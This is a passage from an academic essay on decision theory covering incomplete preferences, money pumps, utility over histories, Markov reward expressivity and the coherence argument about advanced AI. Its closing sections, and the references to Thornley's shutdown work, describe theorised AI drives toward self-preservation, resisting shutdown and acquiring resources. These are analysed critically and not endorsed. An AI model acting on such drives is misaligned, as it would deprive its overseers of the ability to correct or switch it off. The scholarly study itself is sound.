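The veto rule protects Patricia from the Single-Souring Money Pump, since she never leaves her post as an artist. But it doesn't settle what she should do if she has neither job, and Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that some choices have no obvious status quo. The rule can also make her miss a gain. Suppose she can swap art (A) for banking (B), and then swap banking for her old post with an extra $1,000 (A⁺). She vetoes the first swap, so she keeps A when she could have had A⁺.

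### Trading vetoes

Wentworth originally saw no fault in such an agent, but changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell in 2023. They credit the central idea to Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells an earlier conversation with Wentworth.

In one example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few offers to replace it with one that has a different, randomly chosen topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

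| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before the offers begin, they could agree to give up these vetoes. Together they would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

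This could be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers them anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone offers them pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
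|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give up the veto | 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| John gives it up, David does so with probability ⅓ | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

David loses under the simple agreement because anchovy, his favourite of the three, becomes less likely. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise at the moment of signing. In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as without an agreement, but 10% of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so both of them gain.

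If the draw leaves David's veto in place, the pair still won't trade between anchovy and pepperoni. But both toppings now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so a utility function can give them the same number.

The argument generalises to any agent that prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Adding one preference would make the third option more likely and adding another would make it less likely, so some random mix of the two leaves its probability unchanged. That mix moves probability from the worse of the first two options to the better. An agent that keeps making such improvements will stop only when it has no such trio left, and its preferences then fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences. If the same is true of markets, a third party could earn a fee by arranging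 the contracts, so they ask economists who deny that markets act like a single agent why they have not made money this way.

They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the agreement, which is odd unless something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets their preferences. They also need to expect the same offers. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth more than its utility until time runs out or the vegetarians leave. John and David would then have to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

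### Foresight instead of a contract

Thornley replies that the veto rule is at fault, not the gaps. If Patricia foresees both swaps, she knows that keeping A means passing up A⁺, which is better on both of her utility functions. The Caprice Rule therefore requires her to make the first swap, and she ends up with B or A⁺ without committing herself to anything. Petersen argues similarly in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the argument assumes an agent that looks one step ahead and gives up what it has only for something it prefers.

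A myopic Patricia misses out on A⁺, but she doesn't know it was available, so the loss gives her no reason to change her preferences. The same defence would work for a myopic agent with cyclic preferences, who is happy with every trade as she makes it. If either agent changes, it will be because some process selects for good results, as evolution and machine learning do. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a prediction about such processes. Thornley adds that human designers might want to keep the gaps. A process that selects strongly for results might also produce foresight, and then it would not need to remove the gaps.

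Thornley also denies that completing a myopic agent's preferences must help. Suppose a designer thinks two money pumps equally likely. Both begin with a choice between A and B. In the first, taking B leads to a further choice between B and A⁺. In the second, taking A leads to a further choice between A and B⁺. The agent can't tell them apart at the start and takes A with probability p. It pursues a dominated strategy if it takes A in the first pump or B in the second, so the probability of this is

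0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The figure is still 0.5 whether the designer makes the agent always take A or always take B. If the first pump had a probability of 0.6, always taking B would reduce the figure to 0.4, but only foresight could reduce it further.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the later choices. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it has a gap between two options, and the designer can instead make it always choose A⁺ over B and B⁺ over A.

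| Final outcome | Coin toss at every gap | Later choices fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | ⅜ | ¼ |
| A⁺ | ⅛ | ¼ |
| B | ⅜ | ¼ |
| B⁺ | ⅛ | ¼ |

The agent still pursues a dominated strategy half the time, but probability has moved from A to A⁺ and from B to B⁺, which is the kind of improvement Wentworth and Lorell had in mind. The new behaviour also fits an ordering in which A and B tie, and A⁺ and B⁺ tie above them. In the first pump, the agent only exchanges B for A⁺, which it does not prefer to B, so whether it should welcome the change depends on the puzzle of opaque sweetening. It should if Francis and Gustafsson are right about Stochastic Dominance. Thornley's example therefore shows that a commitment about A and B alone may achieve nothing, but it does not show that every commitment would be useless.

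### Offers that may never come

Wentworth answers that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be able to make. When someone offers John and David anchovy pizza in exchange for their mushroom pizza, they can't tell whether they will later be offered pepperoni. This problem is hard to see in small decision trees, where nearly every possible trade has a probability of zero.

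Thornley responds by treating later choices as parts of a lottery. Suppose Patricia thinks there is a 50% chance that, if she moves to the bank, someone will later offer her A⁺, and she knows she would accept. Moving then amounts to an even chance of A⁺ or B. With the scores used earlier, that lottery is worth 5.05 on both of her utility functions, while A is worth 2 on the money function and 8 on the creative one. She therefore has a gap between moving and staying, so she may stay without turning down anything she prefers.

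She ranks A⁺ above A and does not rank B below A, but this doesn't show that moving can't hurt her, because her gap between A and B is not a tie.

This dispute is mostly about whether the mathematics applies to real agents. Given a tree, its probabilities and a set of utility functions, anyone can calculate which plans are better than others on every function, but Wentworth doubts that real agents face anything like such a tree. Petersen replies that the theorems about Dynamic Strong Maximality place no limit on the tree's size, so they apply as long as some tree faithfully represents the agent's problem and the agent applies the rule to it. That is true, but an agent with limited time may be unable to apply the rule. Fixed preferences might then serve as a substitute for a plan that would take too long to work out. How good a substitute they are depends on which offers are common in the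 agent's environment, which can't be determined from a theorem.

### Does remembering fill the gaps?

Even an agent that never signs a contract might lose its gaps gradually. Each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later, and after enough choices little freedom may remain. Petersen calls this "trammelling", and says in a comment on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* (2023) that the term is Petersen's own coinage. Thornley accepts in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents that face a wide enough variety of choices will eventually behave like agents with complete preferences.

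One of Petersen's examples shows how an agent with gaps can come to act on a complete ordering. The agent has gaps between every version of A and every version of B. It takes either A or B⁺, then takes either A⁺ or B, and keeps both prizes.

| Prizes | Permitted at the start? |
|---|---|
| A and A⁺ | Yes |
| A and B | No, because A⁺ and B⁺ are better versions of both |
| B⁺ and A⁺ | Yes |
| B⁺ and B | Yes |

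If the agent takes A first, it must then take A⁺, although it has a gap between A⁺ and B. The first choice seems to have filled that gap.

Petersen disagrees, and distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit from what it actually does. The agent's preferences permitted three plans at the start, and would permit them again if it faced the same tree. No ordering that values each prize separately could permit all three. The first and third pairs would tie only if A tied with B⁺, and the third and fourth only if A⁺ tied with B. But B⁺ is better than B, so it would be better than A⁺ and therefore better than A, which contradicts the first tie. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option.

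Wentworth objects that the agent's behavior is what matters in practice. On this view, an agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, so the trammelling has happened all at once.

Suppose an agent has finitely many utility functions, knows the whole tree and its probabilities, and can choose between plans at random. By the same reasoning as in Pearce's theorem about mixtures, if no other plan is better on every function, the agent's plan maximises some weighted average of the functions. Its behaviour in that tree therefore fits a single utility function, whichever permissible plan it picks. But its preferences don't determine the weights, so two agents with the same gaps can follow plans that fit different weights without either making a mistake. Wentworth is right that someone who watches one agent carry out one plan may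 find no trace of a gap, but, as Petersen points out, they can't infer from this what the agent would have done if it had started again.

### When new options appear

The distinction between permitted and actual choices is less helpful when an agent faces a choice it had never considered, because the agent cannot permit or rule out in advance an option it is unaware of. Petersen studies this case in decision trees without chance events, where an outcome the agent thought was final leads to another choice.

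If the later choice contains only options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. The option the agent was heading for is still available and permissible, and the agent may choose as freely as before among the options that were permissible at the start.

Suppose Patricia turns down A for B and then unexpectedly has to choose between A⁻ and B⁺. Her preferences leave a gap between these two. But Petersen extends the rule so that an agent avoids anything worse than an option it knowingly passed up. A⁻ is worse than A, which Patricia turned down, so she must take B⁺.

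Petersen proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. No matter how the tree grows, the best options from different classes never exclude one another, so the agent always has an arbitrary choice among at least as many options as there are classes. An agent with two classes, for example, can always choose the best option from either class.

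The guarantee covers only the best option in each class, and an agent may spend most of its time choosing among worse ones. The proof also assumes that comparability is transitive, which isn't true for Patricia. She can compare a bank job that comes with a $60,000 raise to both an ordinary bank job and a post as an artist, but she can't compare the last two with each other. Her options therefore don't fall into separate classes. The assumption suits what Thornley calls global incompleteness, where no improvement, however large, can close a gap. A more limited result does cover Patricia. If some options fall in gaps with one another, and she prefers no other option to any of them, she remains free to choose among them.

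### Has an agent any reason to keep its gaps?

An agent usually has a reason to protect its strict preferences. If Patricia prefers A to A⁻, she won't want to become someone who prefers A⁻, because that person would choose the option she now likes less. She doesn't have this reason to protect a gap. If she has a gap between art and banking, she has no objection now to becoming someone who prefers art and chooses it. *The Shutdown Problem* treats it as an unsolved difficulty that agents may fill their gaps even if they don't need to do so to avoid losses.

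The agent has a reason not to fill the gaps in her preferences carelessly, because some ways of filling them would make her preferences cyclic. But she can avoid cycles by settling on fixed weights for her two utility functions, so this is only a reason to fill the gaps consistently.

Thornley suggests that the time and computing power needed to rewrite its preferences might be enough to stop an agent from completing them. If the only effect is to make the agent favour one of two options it had no preference between, it uses those resources for a result it does not prefer. This reason no longer applies if the change saves more resources than it uses. An agent with gaps has to remember what it has turned down or compare whole plans, whereas one with a complete ordering over final outcomes can ignore the options it has lost. For an agent with limited memory, that saving could be a better reason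 to complete its preferences than the threat of a money pump.

Thornley therefore relies on what designers can train an agent to do. If an agent can make a plan and stick to it, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences in advance, whether or not philosophers consider sticking to the plan rational. This is a good answer to the claim that gaps must disappear, but it doesn't show that they will last. An agent with no reason either to fill its gaps or to keep them could lose them through further training or by accident.

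### Could an observer tell?

An observer who sees an agent go through one decision tree can always find a preference ordering that fits its choices. The observer can suppose that all the permissible outcomes are tied and that the agent prefers each of them to every other outcome. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, for example, A and B would be tied, and both would rank above A⁻.

To detect the gaps, the observer has to see choices that earlier ones do not affect. In Petersen's example, an agent may choose A⁺ or B from {A⁺, A, B}, and A⁺ or B⁺ from {A⁺, B, B⁺}. No complete ordering fits both menus, because if A⁺ and B were tied, B⁺ would rank above A⁺. But a single choice from each menu might not reveal this, so the observer needs to offer each menu repeatedly and make sure the agent does not remember its previous choices.

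Thornley offers a sequence of trades as a test. An agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B⁺. If each swap reveals a preference or a tie, no ordering can explain the refusal. But an agent that prefers A to B⁺ and foresees all three offers could make the same choices, because the first two swaps return it to A at no loss. The test therefore works only if the agent treats each trade as final. A better test might be what the agent will spend resources on. Thornley points out that an agent may reliably take B over A⁻ because it has turned down A, but refuse to spend anything to make B more likely than A⁻, whereas an agent that preferred B would spend at least a little.

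These tests require some control over what the agent faces. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), by Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro, considers observers who cannot choose the menus. If they do not assume completeness, checking whether a set of choices fits any preference relation becomes computationally hard and may even require infinite data.

An observer could also include the agent's past in the description of each option. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears if we count New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as different states. We could do the same for the diner who refuses mushroom pizza only after turning down pepperoni. But no trip leads directly from one of these New York states to the other, so no choice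 between them could show how the traveller ranks them.

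## Orderings over whole histories, and when a reward function can express them

Splitting New York into two states gives Wentworth's traveller an ordering. The same method works for any agent with a fixed way of behaving if we treat each history, the full sequence of situations and actions, as a separate outcome. The agent's behaviour then maximises some utility function, even if it looked cyclical when we described only where the agent ended up.

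### A utility function for every policy

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face, given everything that has happened so far. It is deterministic if it always specifies exactly one action. For any deterministic policy, we can assign utility 1 to each history in which the agent always takes the action the policy specifies, and 0 to all other histories.

1. If the agent follows the policy, it ends up with a history of utility 1 however chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1.
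2. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy does better.
3. Any policy with some chance of leading to a different action has some chance of utility 0, so its expected utility is below 1.

Any other policy that ties with the original differs from it only in situations that never arise. The ranking of lotteries over histories comes from an expected-utility function, so it satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

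The professor who pays the dean three times ends up with his first contract, $60 poorer. The function gives utility 1 to the history in which he accepts all three offers. On this description he has no cyclic preferences, because it doesn't rank the contracts at all. He also got what he paid for, the sequence of trades, just as a tourist who buys three train tickets and ends the day at home gets the trip she wanted. The diner who refuses mushroom pizza only after turning down pepperoni and Sen's polite guest now have orderings too.

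The proof works only for deterministic policies. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, a utility function can fit its behaviour only by ranking them equally. The same function fits an agent that always takes the first action equally well, so it doesn't represent the coin toss.

The function is also useless for prediction, because we need to know the whole policy before we can write the function down. A utility function normally summarizes many preferences in a few numbers. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries to compare, but ten numbers determine the agent's preferences over all of them. When the outcomes are histories, ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 of them, and the agent will experience only one.

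### Shah's twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to argue against inferring goals from the coherence argument, which holds that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies and so act as expected-utility maximisers. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reasoning to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed, so behaviour can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

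One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it does nothing else. A robot that planned its actions to twitch as many times as possible over the coming century would protect its motors and secure a power supply, while Shah's robot would twitch until something broke. Both robots maximise some utility function, so we can't tell from that fact alone which one we have.

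The *Comment* accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also argues against Shah. A natural way to resist the argument is to restrict which utility functions count, which can be done in several ways.

We could require utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. The professor's three trades then count as a loss again, because they return him to the same contract with less money. But this excludes ordinary goals, such as climbing a mountain on foot rather than reaching the same summit by cable car. We could include the climber's memories in the state, but then utility depends on the past again, and an agent that remembers everything is never in the same state twice. The restriction also allows a function that gives every state the same utility, which fits any behaviour.

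Another idea is to allow only simple utility functions. This excludes a robot that follows a long list of arbitrary movements, because its function has to include the list. It doesn't exclude Shah's robot, whose function takes one sentence to state.

A better reply appeals to how agents come about. If a training process scores only final results, an agent gains nothing by returning to where it started, and may lose resources that would have improved its score. We could therefore treat two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes the agent would score them differently. This seems a sensible way to predict what trained agents will care about. But it adds a premise about training, and Shah concluded that the argument needs some such premise. And if trainers reward following a procedure, the agent may well care about more than where it ends up.

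### Which differences may count

Philosophers have discussed the same problem as a threat to the axioms, since an axiom that nobody can violate requires nothing. John Broome proposed in 1991 that we count two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's version, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts them as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. If rationality permits a preferential gap between two outcomes but forbids preferring either, Gustafsson's principle counts them as different and Broome's counts them as the same. Gustafsson thinks such gaps are irrational, so his view rules this case out.

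Even a sensible split of an outcome can make preferences impossible to test. The person discussed earlier prefers staying at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose we distinguish staying at home instead of going to Rome from staying at home instead of going mountaineering. The person might still prefer mountaineering to staying at home instead of going to Rome, which would complete a cycle. But no trader can exploit the cycle, because nobody can offer a choice between those two options. If mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative to staying at home.

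Gustafsson replies that the person may care about being a coward but not about the list of alternatives as such. We should therefore describe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward. Someone could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so a money pump is possible again. Gustafsson's reply works when we can say what the person cares about without mentioning the other options. It fails for someone who cares about the other options themselves, unless that concern is irrational.

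The professor might have such a concern. Suppose he prefers A⁻, his first contract less $20, to contract B, but prefers B to having A⁻ when he could have kept A for free. He would then refuse the last trade in the original money pump. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about having been money-pumped for its own sake, because the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost by the last offer. This is consistent with his premise about paying for what one could keep for free, since the professor can no longer keep A for free at that point.

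In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for the $20 first, while the professor still has A and has no sunk costs. Gustafsson answers in three steps.

1. Once the professor has refused to pay, nobody can pump him any more, so his dislike of being pumped has no effect on his later choices. He would therefore still take B at the second offer.
2. He can foresee this, so he knows that refusing to pay will lead to B.
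3. Since he knows he will not end up with A for free, he should already treat that possibility as lost. Caring about it is again a concern with a sunk cost.

The third step is in tension with the original complaint that the professor paid for A when he could have kept it for free. Gustafsson can reconcile the two because he is criticising the professor's preferences, not the payment. But then the free contract matters when we criticise the professor but not when he decides what to do. The professor would not obviously be confused if he judged his own options by the standard we apply to him.

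Many people also care about the past in other ways that seem reasonable, such as whether they earned their money or stole it, and whether they kept a promise to someone who has since died. Many would accept a somewhat worse contract to avoid bribing a corrupt dean. We can separate that attitude from the one Gustafsson criticises by replacing the dean with a machine that makes the same offers and benefits nobody. If the professor still prefers B to A⁻ only because A was once free, it is hard to see what he gains. Gustafsson therefore seems right about this concern, though the axioms alone don't show it.

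These principles do not answer Shah's objection, however, because a preference for histories full of twitching satisfies every axiom. To exclude it, we would have to claim both that caring about twitching is irrational and that advanced AI systems will care only about what it is rational to care about. The second claim is about the values such systems will have, which we were supposed to learn from the coherence argument.

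### Rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning restricts utility functions for a practical reason. An agent in a given state takes an action, receives a number called a reward and moves to another state. It learns to maximise its expected total reward, and designers often multiply the reward at each successive step by another factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current state and action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

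A reward function orders histories by their total reward, but it cannot produce every order. Suppose there is only one state, and the agent chooses L or R twice. We want it to repeat its first action, so we prefer both LL and RR to both LR and RL. Let l be the reward for L and r the reward for R. Preferring LL to LR requires l > r, but preferring RR to RL requires r > l, so no reward function can produce this order.

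| History | Total reward |
|---|---|
| LL | l + γl |
| RR | r + γr |
| LR | l + γr |
| RL | r + γl |

The totals for LL and RR add up to (1 + γ)(l + r), and so do the totals for LR and RL. But if LL and RR each had a higher total than LR and RL, the first sum would be greater. So no choice of l, r and γ can express our preferences. Setting different rewards for the first and second steps doesn't help, because each pair of histories still contains each action once at each step.

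A utility function over histories can express them by giving 1 to LL and RR and 0 to the others, so the preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The difficulty is that the right reward for the second action depends on the first, which the state does not record. If we replace the single state with three, "start", "after L" and "after R", we can give a reward of 1 for L in "after L", 1 for R in "after R", and 0 for everything else. If γ is above 0, LL and RR then have a higher total reward than LR and RL.

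Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that this problem affects three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of histories. For each kind, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to move around a grid always in the same direction, no matter which. Another, in an environment with two states and two actions, is to take each action in exactly one of the states. The reason is much the same as for L and R. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well.

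Abel and colleagues also give a different kind of example, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Two policies that differ only there lead to the same histories and earn the same rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies lead to.

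An efficient algorithm can determine whether a suitable reward exists for Alice's task. The value of a policy is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often Bob expects to take each action in each state. Alice's task therefore becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues tried this on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

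These limits do not weaken Shah's argument. Markov rewards cannot express certain rankings of several histories or policies, but they can fit any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. We can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy specifies and 0 otherwise, which applies the earlier proof one step at a time. For example, a reward of 1 for each twitch fits the twitching robot.

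### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues identify which orderings of histories a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes u. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent or its designer may have to remember the whole history to calculate each reward.

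To obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Write tX for a history or lottery X with the step t added at the beginning. The axiom requires each step t to have a discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all X and Y

u(tX) − u(tY) = γ(t) × (u(X) − u(Y)).

Under the axiom, adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference in utility between them but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, without mentioning utility. For example, if γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of tX or Y and an even chance of tY or X, so when X and Y are equally likely, the agent doesn't mind which of them follows the extra step t.

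It is easy to see how the axiom produces a reward. Let Y be the empty history, with utility 0. Then tY is just the step t, and the equation becomes

u(tX) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(X).

The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step, u(t), plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this equation repeatedly breaks the whole history down into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that an ordering has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five axioms, and that the reward is unique except for its unit of measurement.

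The preference for repeating an action violates the fifth axiom. Since LL is better than LR, the axiom implies that L alone is better than R alone. Since RR is better than RL, it also implies that R alone is better than L alone. Allowing a different discount factor for each action therefore does not help.

According to Bowling and colleagues, Silviu Pitis was the first to analyse the standard objectives of reinforcement learning using decision theory, in 2019. Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, and added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that justify a discount factor that depends on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh built on this in 2022 with a condition called memorylessness, which requires that X ≽ Y if and only if tX ≽ tY. If we allow discount factors of any positive size, temporal γ-indifference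 and memorylessness are equivalent given the other four axioms.

Memorylessness is closely related to separability, since both prevent the past from affecting how an agent ranks possible futures. But whether preferences are memoryless depends on how we describe the steps. The preferences in our example violate the condition if we describe a step only as "L", but satisfy it if we treat "L after L" and "L after R" as different steps. Philosophers ask which of these distinctions an agent may rationally care about, while engineers care more about whether the state can hold the information and whether the agent can still learn with so many states.

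In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence and a preference relation to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. Asking which orderings a Markov reward can produce is then like asking what can be said in a particular language.

### Gaps between endless policies

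Bowling and colleagues assume completeness in addition to the fifth axiom, so the agent can rank all lotteries over finite histories. But it may not be able to rank all policies that run forever. They define one policy as at least as preferred as another if, from some point on, the lottery over histories it has produced so far is always at least as preferred as the other's. Without discounting, this definition can't rank a policy that earns rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on against one that earns 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, because the policy with the higher total changes at every step.

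| Steps so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy's total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Second policy's total | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as preferred as the other. Giving either policy an extra half point at the start would not change this. The gap therefore remains after a small improvement, as Patricia's gap between art and banking does, even though every finite history has an exact number.

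A related problem arises when people teach an agent by comparing short clips of its behaviour. A chess player may prefer a clip in which White captures the queen only because the capture makes a win more likely. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore model such comparisons with two functions, a reward for what happens in the clip and an estimate of what will follow. They prove that, under their axioms, the recovered reward function matches the person's preferences over complete histories, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. But one of those axioms is that a Markov reward can express the person's preferences.

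### More rewards or more memory

If one reward cannot express a task, a designer might use several. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. Bowling and colleagues point out that this added expressive power requires violating at least one of the five axioms.

Constrained problems are one illustration. In these, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. Suppose a self-driving taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected delay to ten minutes or less. It prefers earning £10 with a ten-minute delay to earning £30 with a twenty-minute delay, because the second breaks the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with earning nothing and causing no delay, the first mixture has expected earnings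 of £5 and an expected delay of five minutes, and the second has £15 and ten minutes. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the taxi now prefers the second, which violates independence.

Lexicographic preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity. The taxi might compare options by safety first and consider earnings only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterises the memoryless preferences that require a list of rewards ranked in this way, and gives a simple condition under which a single reward is not enough. It also shows that the best policies under such a ranking keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike the best policies in constrained problems.

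Adding more Markov rewards does not help an agent that needs to know what it did earlier. The designer can instead use a reward machine, which keeps track of certain events and sets the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment with an ordering of policies that reward machines can induce and Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always avoid A" or "eventually reach B", can also induce this ordering. But in a different environment, Markov rewards can induce an ordering that the logic cannot.

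Some goals require the agent to remember a number. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the number it did not receive, so that its total is always 1. Once the state records the first number, a Markov reward can favour this policy. The reward still cannot express all of the agent's preferences, because a penalty for variance violates independence. The agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but if the penalty is large enough, it prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents whose state includes a running total, which allows goals like keeping a total within a given range.

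How much an agent has to remember depends on its preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest sufficient memory for preferences over consumption plans with a fixed end date. The method merges two histories if they lead to the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, and this remains true after any further step they share. The same idea applies to an agent that must repeat one action, L or R, for twenty steps. There are 1,048,576 possible histories, but after the first step the agent needs to remember only whether it has always chosen L, always chosen R or mixed the two.

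Haskell's derivation assumes that the agent ranks the plans available after each history and also ranks combinations of a past and a future, such as the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one. Haskell needs the comparisons between different pasts to decide which histories to merge. But an agent can choose only how to continue from the history it has, so no choice it makes along the way could reveal those comparisons.

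## The argument that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility

Researchers who predict that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility usually don't mean that some function over whole histories will fit whatever the agents do. They mean that an agent will have stable goals, such as earning money or winning chess games, and will pursue them consistently in new situations. Their main reason is the coherence argument:

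1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

Many who accept this conclusion go on to infer that such agents will resist shutdown and seek resources and power.

The usual support for the first premise comes from results known as coherence theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still gives them as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, and uses the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as its example.

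### From vulnerabilities to drives

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improving systems will converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described. He explained why in a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He thought it hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated origin must obey a particular list of axioms, and more convincing to show that disobeying them would leave the system worse off.

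Omohundro therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", which are ways of using up resources for no benefit by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive round in circles, wasting time and energy, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

Omohundro also anticipated the objection that most agents never encounter a money pump. He gave the example of a bird that spent a month attacking its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car. Evolution would remove that habit only if shiny bumpers were common where the birds lived. But Omohundro said a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove any it found. This answer applies only to systems that can redesign themselves, and only if the search is worth the effort.

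In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) derives four "drives" from expected-utility maximisation: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition of resources, and creativity. He describes them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. For example, a chess program can't win games once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. More matter and energy would help it win more games, so it also has a reason to acquire them.

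The qualification is needed because expected-utility maximisation alone implies none of these drives. For example, an agent whose utility is 1 if it is off within the hour and 0 otherwise will try to switch itself off. The inference to power-seeking also needs a premise about which goals AI agents will have, such as the claim in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better outcomes.

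In 2015, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument less dependent on self-improvement in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Programmers, a training process or the agent itself might remove wasteful behaviour. It is enough that spending $150 on circular taxi rides counts as a problem and that a better alternative is easy to find, even if rationality is not a goal.

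Yudkowsky also describes how an agent with preferences like Allais's can lose money. The agent pays a penny to swap one gamble for another and, after a die roll, pays another penny to swap back. Like the ticket-holder who pays twice to get her original ticket back, such an agent loses money only if it is naive.

### What the cited theorems say

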